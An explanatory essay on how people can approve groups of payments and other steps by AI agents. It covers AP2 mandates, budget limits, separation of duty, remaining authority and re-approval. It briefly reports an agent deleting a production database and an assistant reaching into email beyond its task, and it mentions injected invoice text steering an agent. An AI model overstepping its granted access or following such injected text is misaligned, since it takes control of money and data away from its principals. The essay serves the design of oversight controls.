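The targets, amounts and recipients should be known or tightly bounded when the principal approves the steps. Otherwise the agent makes the real choice afterward. The three invoices can have exact approvals, but C's delivery charge needs a bounded one.

An approval can be limited to one type of operation and still restrict very little. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for agent builders from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers approvals that carry over to later operations. It recommends tying each one to a specific command, resource or "parameter shape", the form that the command's inputs may take. It advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of some type whatever its inputs, because they remove human oversight from the whole type. For example, "Pay supplier invoices without asking" is a wildcard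 grant, while "Pay the electricity company's monthly bill, up to 300 dollars" limits the payee, frequency and amount. For high-risk operations, AWS recommends either no lasting grant or a fresh confirmation at fixed intervals.

How tight the limits must be depends on what the principal stands to lose. Someone who asks an agent for a nice birthday present under 40 dollars can leave the choice of item to the agent, because the worst outcome is a bad present. But they will have trouble proving afterwards that the agent got it wrong. American Express has promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's errors, but under its terms, claims may fail if the request used subjective words such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026). Under the company's framework, the customer would approve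 checkable limits, such as the merchant and a maximum budget, before the agent buys anything. The framework had no live integrations when American Express published it in October 2026.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, supports both exact and bounded approvals. A shopping agent uses it to prove to merchants and payment companies that a customer authorised a purchase. The proof is a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the customer approved.

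AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls exact approval "Human Present". The agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the final checkout, and the customer approves that checkout and its payment. In the "Human Not Present" mode, the customer approves a set of limits and leaves. The agent later assembles a checkout, signs it with its own key, and presents it with the limits the customer signed. The merchant and the company that holds the customer's payment details then check that the purchase is within those limits. They must do this with ordinary program code rather than a language model, and the screen where the customer consents may not depend on a language model either.

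AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the limits that a bounded approval can contain. Five of them could apply to the owner's three invoices:

| Limit | What the customer sets | A version for the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | A list of merchants | A, B and C |
| Amount range | The least and most for any one payment | At most 4,000 dollars |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and how many times | On demand, three times |
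| Budget | The most that all the payments may add up to | 10,000 dollars |
| Execution date | The first and last permitted dates | This week |

The terms in the last column would let the agent pay B 4,000 dollars, C 4,000 and A 2,000. All three sums differ from the owner's plan, but the terms allow them because the total is right and the same range applies to every payee on the list. The owner would do better with three mandates that each name one supplier and one sum, which the protocol allows. The specification gives amount ranges in cents but doesn't give a unit for budgets, so a programmer who assumes the wrong unit could get the total wrong by a factor of a hundred.

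(AP2 also ties each payment to a checkout that the merchant has signed. A supplier who emails a PDF invoice couldn't take part without extra software.)

In the specification's own, much tighter example, the customer lets the agent spend up to 200 dollars at one named merchant within the next hour, and the agent buys something for 199. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also limits which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that if a limit turns out to be unclear, the merchant can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the exact checkout. This is a good general rule for bounded approvals, because otherwise somebody other than the customer decides what she meant.

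Verifiable Intent, an open specification from Mastercard, also separates exact approvals from bounded ones. In the copy on Ecosyste.ms, the example of an exact approval is buying three tennis balls for $5.99, and the example of a bounded one is buying a racket and some balls from a named shop for under $300.

Real use is still at an early stage. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports one live purchase, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee under instructions the consumer had given beforehand. It also describes a pilot in Singapore where an agent bought digital services within a business's spending limits. In Britain, the payment company GoCardless launched a chat assistant in September 2026 that helps donors to the food-bank charity Trussell set up a Direct Debit, according to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026). A Direct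 Debit is a much older form of standing approval, for an agreed amount and schedule, and the payer can cancel it at any time. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. PYMNTS reported in April that a FIDO working group would develop it further together with Mastercard's design, so the details may well change.

### Results along the way

Steps should share one approval only if no result during the run could change the principal's answer. Suppose a shop has to email 20,000 customers about a product recall, and the agent first sends the message to ten test addresses. If the owner would want to see the test result before the rest goes out, the test and the full mailing need separate approvals, even though they serve one decision and she knows who all the recipients are.

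This criterion should count only reasonably likely results. Otherwise it would break up every plan, since something could always change the owner's mind, such as the bank collapsing between the payments to A and B. Many likely results don't have to end the group either, because the owner can write down her reaction in advance as a rule that a program can check, such as "pay C only if at least 5,000 dollars would remain in the account". *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes a bank that gets an outside credit rating only for loans above 10,000 euros. The bank can set that rule once, so nobody has to approve the branch each time. A group has to end only where a person must judge the result.

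### The combined effect

The principal should be able to see the combined effect of the steps and decide whether she wants it, because harmless steps can add up to a violation. Money is the easiest case. Dakota, whose payment software lets a firm set spending mandates for agents, requires a limit on the total whenever the firm adds a payee to a mandate. Without that limit, each payee has a separate budget, so adding one increases what the agent can spend even though no approved amount has changed. With a cap of 4,000 dollars per supplier, adding a fourth supplier raises the total from 12,000 dollars to 16,000.

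Programming is an exception. A developer who approves a plan to rework a login system can't judge the combined effect of two hundred edits beforehand. She can still reasonably approve them together, because she can inspect the result at a checkpoint and restore the old version if she dislikes it. The criterion matters most where nobody can undo the steps.

### Irreversible steps by name

Approval is the last chance to prevent a mistake in an irreversible step, so the request should list each of these steps separately from the routine ones. Someone who skims a list of nine items is likely to skim the irreversible ones too. AWS suggests letting agents read without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In the invoice run, the three payments and three emails should each have their own line.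 The three ledger entries can share one because the owner can correct them later.

The final decision on which steps are routine should follow fixed rules, with a model's opinion as an optional addition. If the agent decides, an attacker's text in an invoice could persuade it to classify a transfer as routine. AWS therefore advises against relying on a language model to judge an operation's risk if the model has read the same untrusted content. The agent can propose how to group steps, but for the same reason a fixed rule should move every payment, deletion and outside message to the top of the screen.

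Naming each step doesn't work for the recall notice, which consists of 20,000 irreversible steps. A wrong address would be very hard to spot in a list that long. The owner needs to see the text, the number of recipients, the source of the address list, and any addresses that don't fit the pattern, such as a journalist's.

### Who may say yes?

The same person must be entitled to approve every step in the group, and able to judge it. Many organisations deliberately divide that entitlement. *Separation of duty* is a rule that two different people must carry out two tasks, while *binding of duty* requires the same person for both. dos Santos and Ranise give the example of a bank loan with four tasks: the request ($t_1$), an external credit rating ($t_2$), an internal credit rating ($t_3$) and the final approval ($t_4$). If $\pi(t)$ is the person responsible for task $t$, the bank's rules are

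$$\pi(t_2) \neq \pi(t_3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(t_3) \neq \pi(t_4)$$

One person can't satisfy these rules, so one approval can't cover the loan, even if the tasks otherwise fit together well. Two people are enough if one handles the external rating and the final approval and the other handles the internal rating. If the bank also wanted different people for the external rating and the final approval, it would need three.

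Even when agents carry out the steps, the rule has to be applied to the people they work for. Two agents that work for the same clerk provide no separation, because the clerk controls both. For the small firm, the most useful rule of this kind is that whoever adds a supplier to the list may not approve the first payment to it. Otherwise one person could invent a supplier and pay it. A request to "add supplier D and pay D 900 dollars" combines the two steps that this rule keeps apart.

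Separation of duty can also bring a workflow to a halt. Suppose only Ann may approve loans, while Ann and Bob may both do internal ratings. If Ann does the rating, she may not approve the loan, and nobody else can, although everyone has followed the rules. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to decide whether people can be assigned to tasks so that every task can finish. Dos Santos and Ranise found 78 relevant papers on it and related problems by 2017. It is hard in general, but with two people and four tasks you can solve it by hand. The system should check this before the first step runs, especially if that step is a payment.

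An approver needs both the authority to approve a step and the ability to judge it. The owner of a firm has the authority to approve any change to its customer database, but if she can't understand the change, her approval adds little. That step should go to someone who can understand it, even if this means one more approval.

A sole owner with no staff can't separate duties, so a strict rule requiring separation would stop her from paying any new supplier. She can use weaker substitutes, such as phoning the supplier or waiting a day before the first payment to a new account. These help against mistakes and hijacked agents but don't stop a dishonest owner, though the money she took would be mostly her own.

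### Separable and interdependent steps

A group of steps that meets all six criteria may be either *separable* or *interdependent*. Each separable step is worth doing on its own, whereas the principal wants interdependent steps only if all of them succeed. To find out which kind she has, the owner can imagine that only one step went through and ask whether she would be glad of it. She would be glad to have paid A even if the payments to B and C fell through, so the three supplier payments are separable.

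For each supplier, the email and the ledger entry make sense only if the payment is made, though the payment is worth making on its own. The agent should therefore mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier only after the payment has gone through.

Steps can be separable or interdependent whether the approval is exact or bounded. Approval for a particular flight and hotel at the prices on the screen, for example, would be exact, and the steps would be interdependent. Approval for three delivery charges of up to 900 dollars each would be bounded, and the steps would be separable. The payment limits in AP2 cover amounts, payees and dates in some detail, but none makes one purchase conditional on another.

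The approval request should therefore state which kind a group is, because the two kinds carry different risks. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one will succeed in 9.5 percent of runs. For two invoices, that is a minor nuisance. For a trip, it means nearly one attempt in ten ends with a flight but no hotel, or a hotel but no flight, and a buyer who knew this might want a refundable fare. If nobody has told the agent which kind of group it has, it will have to guess what to do when a step fails, and an agent trained to finish tasks will probably carry on.

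This gives a tired approver another thing to read, but it's only a sentence, and the agent can draft it. The owner can read "Each supplier stands alone" or "book neither unless both are available" in a second or two and know at once whether it's right.

### Each action, the whole plan or only the limits

Some people would approve every consequential action separately instead of grouping them. This works best for a rare, large payment, because the approver sees the exact payee and amount at the last moment, when the information is freshest. It fails when there are many such actions. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, said at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that rules for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion".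 He also wanted agents to have least privilege and short-lived credentials, which reduce risk without requiring anyone's approval. A person who sees only the next action can also miss the combined effect of all the actions.

Approving the plan once lets the principal see the purpose, the total and how the steps connect, but somebody has to write the plan before the facts are known. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals come up during the work and a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't settle the borderline cases. They cite research in which agents did up to 74 percent better on underspecified tasks when they could ask questions along the way. This strongly supports ending a plan approval at the first real surprise, but only weakly supports approving each step of a plan whose details are already known.

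The third option is to approve only limits and outcomes and leave the steps to the agent. This option handles surprises best, and a computer can enforce the limits. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read only one project's files, which a program can check every time without interpreting anything. But an action can stay within the limits and still be a disaster. In July 2025, the coding company Replit's agent deleted a production database, the live data behind a running service. Wang and colleagues say the cause was a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work. Limits also tend to widen, because each "always allow" adds a permission and no product they studied has a principled way to narrow the limits again. Outcomes are harder to enforce than limits, since a payment company can't check whether the agent booked "a good hotel".

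Each of the three suits a different kind of step, which is a reason to mix them within one approval. The approval can specify exact payments, set a limit on the delivery charge, and take its purpose and total from the plan. This reasoning is based on how the approvals are designed, and nobody appears to have tested such a mixture against the alternatives.

### A procedure for grouping steps

The criteria translate into a short routine, which the agent can carry out and a fixed set of rules can check:

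1. Sort the steps by who may approve them and can judge them. Split the list wherever the answer changes.
2. For each approver, put together the steps that serve one decision she would recognise.
3. Write down the target, amount and recipient of each step. Give an exact value if there is one and a limit if there isn't. Leave out any step that has neither.
4. Look for likely results that would change her answer. Turn each into a condition that a program can check, or end the group there.
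5. State the combined effect in a sentence or two. If that proves impossible, make the group smaller, unless she can undo everything in it.
6. Put the irreversible steps first, by name.
7. State whether the steps are separable or interdependent, and which ones have to wait for others.

In the invoice run, the owner may approve all nine steps and can judge them, assuming that the suppliers were already on the list. They serve one decision. With the delivery charge for C included, the request could read as follows:

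> Pay A 4,000 dollars, B 2,500 dollars, and C 3,500 dollars plus delivery of up to 900 dollars, to the accounts on the supplier list. The payments will total at most 10,900 dollars. After each payment goes through, mark that invoice as paid and send the supplier the standard confirmation. The steps for one supplier do not depend on the steps for another.

One yes to this covers all nine steps, and it takes perhaps twenty seconds to read. The group can still come apart if a fact changes before the agent pays:

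| What changes | What happens to the group |
|---|---|
| C's invoice shows a new account number | C drops out until the owner has confirmed the new account. A and B go ahead. |
| B sends a corrected invoice for 2,900 dollars | B drops out, because the approval was for exactly 2,500. |
| The delivery papers for C show 950 dollars | The delivery charge needs a separate, exact approval. |
| A offers 2 percent off for payment today | The owner has to approve 3,920 dollars, unless she had written "at most 4,000". |
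| The bank balance falls to 8,000 dollars | The whole group goes back to the owner, who must choose whom to pay. |

The first four changes each affect only one supplier. The last affects all three, because the owner approved the total on the assumption that the firm could afford it. The fourth shows that an exact approval can be too strict, since no owner would object to paying less. For a price, "at most" is often the better wording, as long as the agent has no reason to underpay.

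The same procedure gives a different result for a flight and a hotel. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when Google introduced AP2, its example was an agent that receives only the dates, the place and a budget, then books travel and lodging at the same time once it finds a combination that fits. In the version reprinted by 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025), the user wants a round trip and a hotel in Palm Springs for the first weekend of November, for $700 in total.

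Here too, one person makes one decision, and she can judge the total. But the approval is almost entirely bounded, because she hasn't chosen an airline, a hotel or either price. The two bookings also depend on each other, so if a fact changes, the agent can't simply drop one and make the other. Suppose the agent has found a flight for 400 dollars and a hotel for 300. If the hotel's price rises to 340 before the agent books, the flight is still available and within the budget, but the agent should no longer buy it unless another hotel is available for 300 or less.

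Placing both bookings at the same moment makes a half-booked trip less likely but still possible, because the airline and the hotel are separate merchants and each checks only its own part of the purchase. A cautious user could let the agent search within the 700 dollars and then approve the exact flight and hotel it finds together. She would know the prices and could check whether the fare is refundable, but the airline might still accept its booking just before the hotel rejects the other.

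## What authority is left when only some steps are done?

Suppose the owner approved all nine steps this morning and is now on a plane. The agent has finished all three steps for supplier A and sent the payment to B, but the bank hasn't confirmed it yet. The *remaining authority* is what the agent may still do under that approval. There are at least four ways to work it out, and they suit different groups of steps.

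| How the approval ends | Which steps it suits | What the agent may do now |
|---|---|---|
| It stands until the plan ends | Reversible work that the owner will inspect as a whole, such as edits to code | Pay C, but also pay A a second time |
| Each completed step uses up its share | Separable steps, such as the three invoices | Pay C 3,500 dollars |
| It lasts only while the facts behind it hold | Commitments that may wait for hours or days, such as payments and insurance policies | Pay C, if the invoice and bank details haven't changed |
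| The whole group loses it when one step becomes impossible | Interdependent steps, such as a flight and a hotel | Pay C, because no supplier's payment depends on another's |

Letting an approval stand until the plan ends works well for code. An agent that reworks a login system may edit the same file ten times and run the tests fifty times. Counting these actions would only get in the way, since the developer can restore the old version. For payments this rule is dangerous, because "pay A 4,000 dollars" is still part of the plan after the agent has paid A, so the approval would also cover a second payment. The approval also needs a clear end point, or an agent that keeps adding steps to its plan will keep its authority indefinitely.

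An approval can follow several of these rules at once. The invoice run needs shares that run out and a check on the facts. A trip needs both, and it also has to stop if either booking becomes impossible.

### Permissions that run out

Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, modeled authorization on the signature on a paper form, which lets someone do certain things for a limited time and makes the signer responsible. The computer equivalent is an *authorization-step*, which records who was entitled to sign and who did, and switches on a set of permissions for a limited period. Unlike in ordinary access control, where someone who holds a permission can use it any number of times, each permission has a usage count that falls with every use, and the system switches the permission off when the count reaches its limit.

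An authorization-step has five basic states. It is *dormant* until a task asks for it, *invoked* while the system processes the request, and *valid* once someone grants it. A valid step can go on *hold*, which suspends its permissions until someone reinstates them. It becomes *invalid* after its last permitted use or when someone revokes it, and the system then deletes it. If "pay A 4,000 dollars" has a usage count of one, the first payment makes it invalid. The agent then has no permission for a second payment and can't use C's permission, because each step's permissions apply only to that step.

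The model can also connect steps. The owner wants the agent to email B only if B's payment has gone through, which takes two rules:

$$\text{email}^{\text{valid}} \rightarrow \text{pay}^{\text{used}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pay}^{\text{used}} < \text{email}^{\text{valid}}$$

The arrow means that if the email permission becomes valid, the agent must also use the payment permission at some point. The second rule requires the payment to come first.

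In Thomas and Sandhu's model, every request is treated as a use and lowers the count, apparently even if the bank refuses it. This prevents duplicate payments, but it would also unlock the email to B after a refused payment, so the email should wait for the bank's confirmation. Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype and reported no tests that might have exposed such problems.

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) extended the idea to rights that change through use. A reader with ten dollars of prepaid credit may open an e-book, and opening it reduces the credit. The system works out whether the right exists when the reader asks, rather than looking up a stored right, and it can check again during use and end the reader's access. It can also require conditions that using the right doesn't change, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

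*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) similarly lets a bank skip the full identity check on contactless card payments of up to 50 euros, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than 150 euros or number no more than five. Each payment uses up some of the allowance, and a new check restores it.

Park and Sandhu let the system update its figures before, during or after use. A music library that charges a dollar an hour can add up the time after each session. But a payment agent has to set the money aside before it sends a payment. If the budget falls only when the bank confirms the payment, the agent can promise the same money to someone else in the meantime.

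### Calculating the remaining authority

The remaining authority is therefore the original grant, less what the agent has used and what it has reserved for pending operations, and it covers only steps whose conditions still hold. For supplier $i$, let $g_i$ be the approved sum, $u_i$ the sum used and $v_i$ the sum reserved. Let $h_i$ be 1 while the conditions for that payment hold and 0 if they don't. The remaining authority is

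$$r_i = h_i\,(g_i - u_i - v_i)$$

| Supplier | Approved | Used | Reserved | Conditions hold? | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 3,500 |

The agent may still spend 3,500 dollars, but only to pay C. Five of the nine steps haven't started, and paying C is the only one it may take now. The ledger entry and email for B have to wait for the bank, and those for C have to wait until C is paid.

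If C's invoice then turns out to list a new account number, $h_C$ becomes 0 and the agent may pay nobody, although 3,500 dollars of the approved money is neither spent nor reserved. If the bank definitely refuses B's payment, the reserved 2,500 dollars returns to B's share and not to C's. (The reason for the refusal, such as a closed account, may itself be a change that ends the approval for B.)

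Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use a stricter kind of bookkeeping for agents that pass budgets to one another. At every moment, the parts of the budget must add up to the amount issued:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another. The system reserves money before the agent sends a payment, quarantines it while the outcome is uncertain, commits it once the payment is settled, and forfeits it if nobody can ever establish what happened. For the invoice run, the sum is $3{,}500 + 0 + 0 + 2{,}500 + 4{,}000 + 0 = 10{,}000$. If the left side came to more than 10,000, an error would have created authority that the owner never gave. The equation only tracks amounts, so it would still balance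 with 3,500 dollars available after C's account number had changed. The system therefore also has to check facts such as the account number.

### Can a saving on A go to C?

Suppose the owner has approved one payment to A of "at most 4,000 dollars", and the agent pays 3,920 because A offers 2 percent off. If the owner approved exactly 3,500 dollars for C, the agent can't add the 80 dollars it saved to C's payment. It also can't send the 80 dollars to A, because that would be a second payment. The system therefore has to count payments as well as dollars.

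Under a bounded approval the answer depends on where the limits are. Take the fuller version of the owner's request, which allows C up to 900 dollars for delivery and sets a total of 10,900 for all three suppliers. With a total limit $G$, the formula becomes

$$r_i = h_i \min\left(g_i - u_i - v_i,\;\; G - \sum_j (u_j + v_j)\right)$$

After a payment of 3,920 dollars to A and with 2,500 reserved for B, the total would leave 4,480 dollars for C, but C's own limit of 4,400 applies because it is lower. If the delivery charge is 950 dollars, the agent has to ask, even though the whole run would still cost 30 dollars less than the owner allowed. If she had set only the total, the agent could have spent the saving and paid up to 980 dollars for delivery. That is convenient, but any fixed total would also let an agent that favors C shift money to it.

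European payment rules make a similar distinction. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking*, if the payer knows the exact amount in advance, the final amount must match it. If a card payment's final amount is still unknown, the customer's authentication covers anything up to the amount she agreed to. For a higher amount, her bank must authenticate her again or decline the payment. The banking industry had asked for more leeway. For example, when an online grocer weighs vegetables overnight, the bill can rise slightly while the customer is asleep. Under the Authority's answer, the grocer can avoid waking her to authenticate again by having her agree to a high enough maximum when she orders.

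### Limits that several agents share

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, and a limit that works for one agent may then fail for two. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy only one item. It hands the job to two purchasing agents and allows each one purchase. Both keep to their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

A shared counter prevents this only if checking it and reserving from it are one indivisible operation. Otherwise, both agents can read "one left" before either has reserved anything, and both will buy. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a quick preliminary check that rejects an operation too large for the budget but reserves nothing. It also describes a reservation that records the most an operation could use before it starts and adjusts the figure afterward. For C's invoice, the agent would reserve 4,400 dollars, and if it paid only 4,200,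 the system would release the other 200.

Many credentials can't track on their own how much authority is left. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving what one agent has delegated to another, can put a 50-cent budget on a credential, but the check at each call doesn't add up what the holder has already spent. The surrounding system has to keep that total. Otherwise, an agent with a 50-cent credential could presumably make several 40-cent purchases.

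Another solution is to divide the budget before handing it over. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, any allowance that one agent gives another is subtracted from the giver's own. An early version let an agent raise its own allowance by giving away a negative amount, but the next version fixed this. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, reserves each sub-agent's limit from the parent agent's remaining budget. It also sends every request for review to the human principal, so a parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's request.

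Zhu and Wang show that agents sometimes must divide the budget in advance. If two agents lose contact, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last shared dollar, so they can safely keep working only with money divided between them beforehand. The same share can also reach one agent by two routes. If two agents each refer a third to C's 3,500 dollars, the third agent has 3,500 dollars, not 7,000. Zhu and Wang tested these rules on formal models and in small experiments where they deliberately crashed the software, but not in a working payment system.

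Dividing a budget among agents can leave one with money it doesn't need while another has run out. This isn't a problem for the three exact invoices, because B's money could never have gone to C. It matters more for a travel budget, where savings on a flight could pay for a better hotel.

### When the facts change

An approval can go out of date before anyone uses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented application for commercial property insurance, case 8871. A program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An AI agent summarizes them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter approves, but the rules require a senior underwriter because the insured value is 8.2 million dollars. A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before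 the agent issues the policy, an inspector reports a fourth exception.

The senior underwriter's approval is genuine and still on file, but it was for a property with three exceptions. Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the approval, which stays in the record, from the *allowance*, the system's current permission to act on it. The system records every fact and rule the decision relied on. A relevant change to any of them cancels the allowance, and the system checks the allowance once more just before acting.

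The allowance doesn't come back if the old facts return. In another of their examples, an agent may approve insurance claims below 5,000 dollars and approves one for 4,800. A revised estimate then raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, so the approval lapses. If another revision brought the figure back to 4,800, the claim would still need a new decision. This is sensible for C's bank details, since an account number that changes and then changes back is a good reason to phone the supplier. It seems too strict for a bank balance that dips for an hour. It would be better to put that payment on hold, as Thomas and Sandhu allow, and resume it when the balance recovers.

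Bhadane and colleagues tried their design on 42 cases they had written themselves, with scripted actions in place of a live agent. They compared it with a system that checks each approval once and never again:

| Result | One check only | Approval tied to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful outside effects, out of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
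| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how well the design works, because a system that never rechecks approvals can't find an outdated one. A simpler system that applied the current rules just before each action would catch many of the same cases, such as the 7,200 dollars that exceeds the 5,000-dollar limit. It might miss the fourth exception in case 8871, though, because a senior underwriter's approval is on file and nothing shows which exceptions she saw. The last row shows a drawback of the design, which is that nearly three times as many actions went to a person. This could add to approval fatigue.

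Much therefore depends on which facts count. In five further cases, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after the approval. The system reconsidered its decisions 74 times and canceled five approvals needlessly when any change counted, but did neither when only the listed facts counted. However, the researchers had listed the facts by hand, and if a list leaves one out, an outdated approval will stay in force. For the payment to C, the list should include at least the account number, the amount owed, whether the invoice is still unpaid, and whether the firm has enough money.

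The European rules for payments in a batch are much stricter. The customer's authentication covers the total and the payees she specified. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, changing, adding or deleting any account number in the batch invalidates the authentication. If the owner had authenticated one batch for all three suppliers and C's account number changed before the bank accepted it, she would have to authenticate again, and the payments to A and B would wait too. This is stricter than separable payments need, but no one has to judge whether a change matters.

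Time can also end an approval when no known fact has changed. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion article, argues that approval for one payment shouldn't cover a later one just because the person is still logged in. He suggests approving a narrow action for, say, five minutes. This works if the person is at her desk and the agent is ready to act. An owner who boards a plane after approving nine steps needs a longer limit, such as the end of the day, and then the checks on the facts have to do more of the work. (The law has its own rules on when an agent's authority ends.)

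### When one step becomes impossible

Thomas and Sandhu also describe a *composite authorization*, which treats several authorization-steps as one. Their example is a transfer between two bank accounts, which needs one authorization to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. The designer picks a *critical set* of steps, and the composite is valid only while all of them are valid.

For a trip, the flight and the hotel form the critical set. If the only suitable hotel sells out before the agent has booked anything, the approval for the flight ends. A rental car could be an optional extra outside the critical set. The flight and hotel would still be approved if no car were available, but the approval for the car would end if the hotel sold out. The three supplier payments need no common critical set, so a problem with paying B doesn't affect the payment to C.

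Taken literally, the rule would cancel the approval for the hotel once the flight was booked, because a step also becomes invalid after its last permitted use. A working system has to distinguish a completed step from a failed or revoked one. Thomas and Sandhu described composites only briefly and left rules for all-or-nothing groups to later work.

Whether a step has become impossible depends on what the owner approved. If she approved one particular hotel, the group of steps loses its approval when that hotel is full. If she approved any hotel for up to 300 dollars, the agent can keep looking, so an approval that sets limits remains usable in more situations than one that names an exact choice. If the agent has already booked the flight, ending the approval prevents further purchases but doesn't settle whether the agent may cancel the flight.

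### Choices within a grant and changes to it

An agent can make choices within its grant without a new approval, but it needs one to widen the grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a one-word answer can widen a grant. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether it may release a draft to outsiders, and the source can answer only "yes" or "no". A "yes" could lead to the release of confidential data, so the workflow has to check that the source is entitled to give that answer. A principal can also authorize some adaptation in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within set limits.

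In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a checker that enforces this distinction during a run. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times in a calendar without reading email or contacting anyone. The assistant's login also works for email and messages. After reading the calendar, the assistant decides to search related emails, and it may then send someone a message to reschedule. The email and messaging tools would accept these requests, but the task included neither action.

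The checker keeps a record of the authority available for later steps, the *authorization basis*. If $R_{i-1}$ is the set of resources available before step $i$ and $C_i$ is the set that the step permits for continuing, the new set is

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap C_i$$

This set can shrink but never grow, and the same is true of the permitted actions and purposes. The email search is outside the basis, so the checker blocks it before it runs. A blocked step adds nothing to the record that a later step could use as support. For the invoices, a system like this could require the bank's receipt before the agent emails B, so a refused payment would never justify the email.

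In a test of 1,248 constructed workflows, Zhang and colleagues' checker missed none of the 1,008 it should have blocked, while the best simpler method missed 509. But they built the test from the same rules the checker enforces, so this result mainly shows that the software follows its specification. A second test is more informative because it used plans that a language model had written without seeing those rules. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (93 percent), and the best simpler method blocked 163 of the 237 it reached (69 percent). Zhang and colleagues had left out the ambiguous cases, which are probably harder.

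The prototype also blocks any step that uses results from more than one earlier step. It would therefore stop the agent from writing the owner a summary based on all three receipts. Its rules don't cover amounts of money, so a firm would still need to track each supplier's share.

### When to ask again

The agent should make a new request when:

- a payee, account number, delivery address or similar term changes
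- an amount or quantity goes above its limit, or differs at all under an exact approval
- a fact that the principal relied on is no longer true, such as a sufficient bank balance
- the agent needs a tool, a service or data that the approval didn't cover
- the approval has expired, or the agent has already used its share
- a step in an interdependent group has become impossible
- the person who approved wasn't entitled to, or the rules on who may approve have changed

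People should not be asked to approve a payment again because of an extra lookup in the bank's system, an event unrelated to the payment, or a lower price when the approval set only a maximum. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold, so that people are mostly asked about wider permissions and real ambiguities.

The new request should show what the agent has done, what is pending, what it hasn't started and what has changed. If C's account number changes while B's payment is pending, the request could read:

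> I paid A 4,000 dollars, marked A as paid and sent A an email notification. I sent B 2,500 dollars at 10:14, but the bank has not confirmed it. I have not yet paid C the 3,500 dollars, or made the ledger entries and sent the emails for B and C. C's account details have changed. The invoice gives an account ending in 7731, but the supplier list has one ending in 2048. May I pay C 3,500 dollars to the account ending in 7731? If you say no, C stays unpaid and nothing else changes.

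Listing B as pending keeps the owner from thinking it is unpaid and telling the agent to pay it again. Showing both account numbers lets her see what she would be accepting, and she can check the new one against an older invoice or by phoning C. The system should fill in the first four entries from its own logs and the bank's records, not from the agent's report of the run.

Tsipursky would also give the person a visible way to ask a question or pass the decision to somebody else. Zhou and Zhang would use the request to tell the person whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For a long batch, the request can include a link to the full list. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* requires only that the payer can check the list of payees if she wishes.

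Tsipursky recommends testing such a process by having an agent present a convincing purchase and then quietly change one term, to see whether employees notice and whether the system cancels the earlier approval.

The request covers only C. If it covered the whole plan again, a quick yes from the owner could restore the agent's authority to pay A. If she agrees to the new account, the system also has to cancel the old approval for C. Otherwise the agent would hold two valid approvals for 3,500 dollars, one for each account, and could pay the same invoice twice without exceeding either.

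## How does the law of agency treat a half-finished mandate?

Courts were deciding what an agent may still do halfway through a job long before software could pay an invoice. Suppose the owner had given the three invoices to a bookkeeper, and the bank refuses the payment to B after he has paid A. Whether he may go on to pay C depends on what he can reasonably believe the owner still wants. (A mandate, in this context, is simply the job a principal gives an agent, unlike the signed records that AP2 calls mandates.)

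The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the main American statement of these rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, and its Restatements summarize what courts have decided. They aren't statutes, but American courts often follow them.

### Does software count as an agent?

In agency law, agency is a relationship between persons, which can include companies. According to a textbook by Kleinberger (2011), a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. On this view, a program that pays the owner's invoices owes her no duty of loyalty, and she can't sue it for exceeding its instructions. The book predates today's AI agents, and courts or legislatures may decide otherwise.

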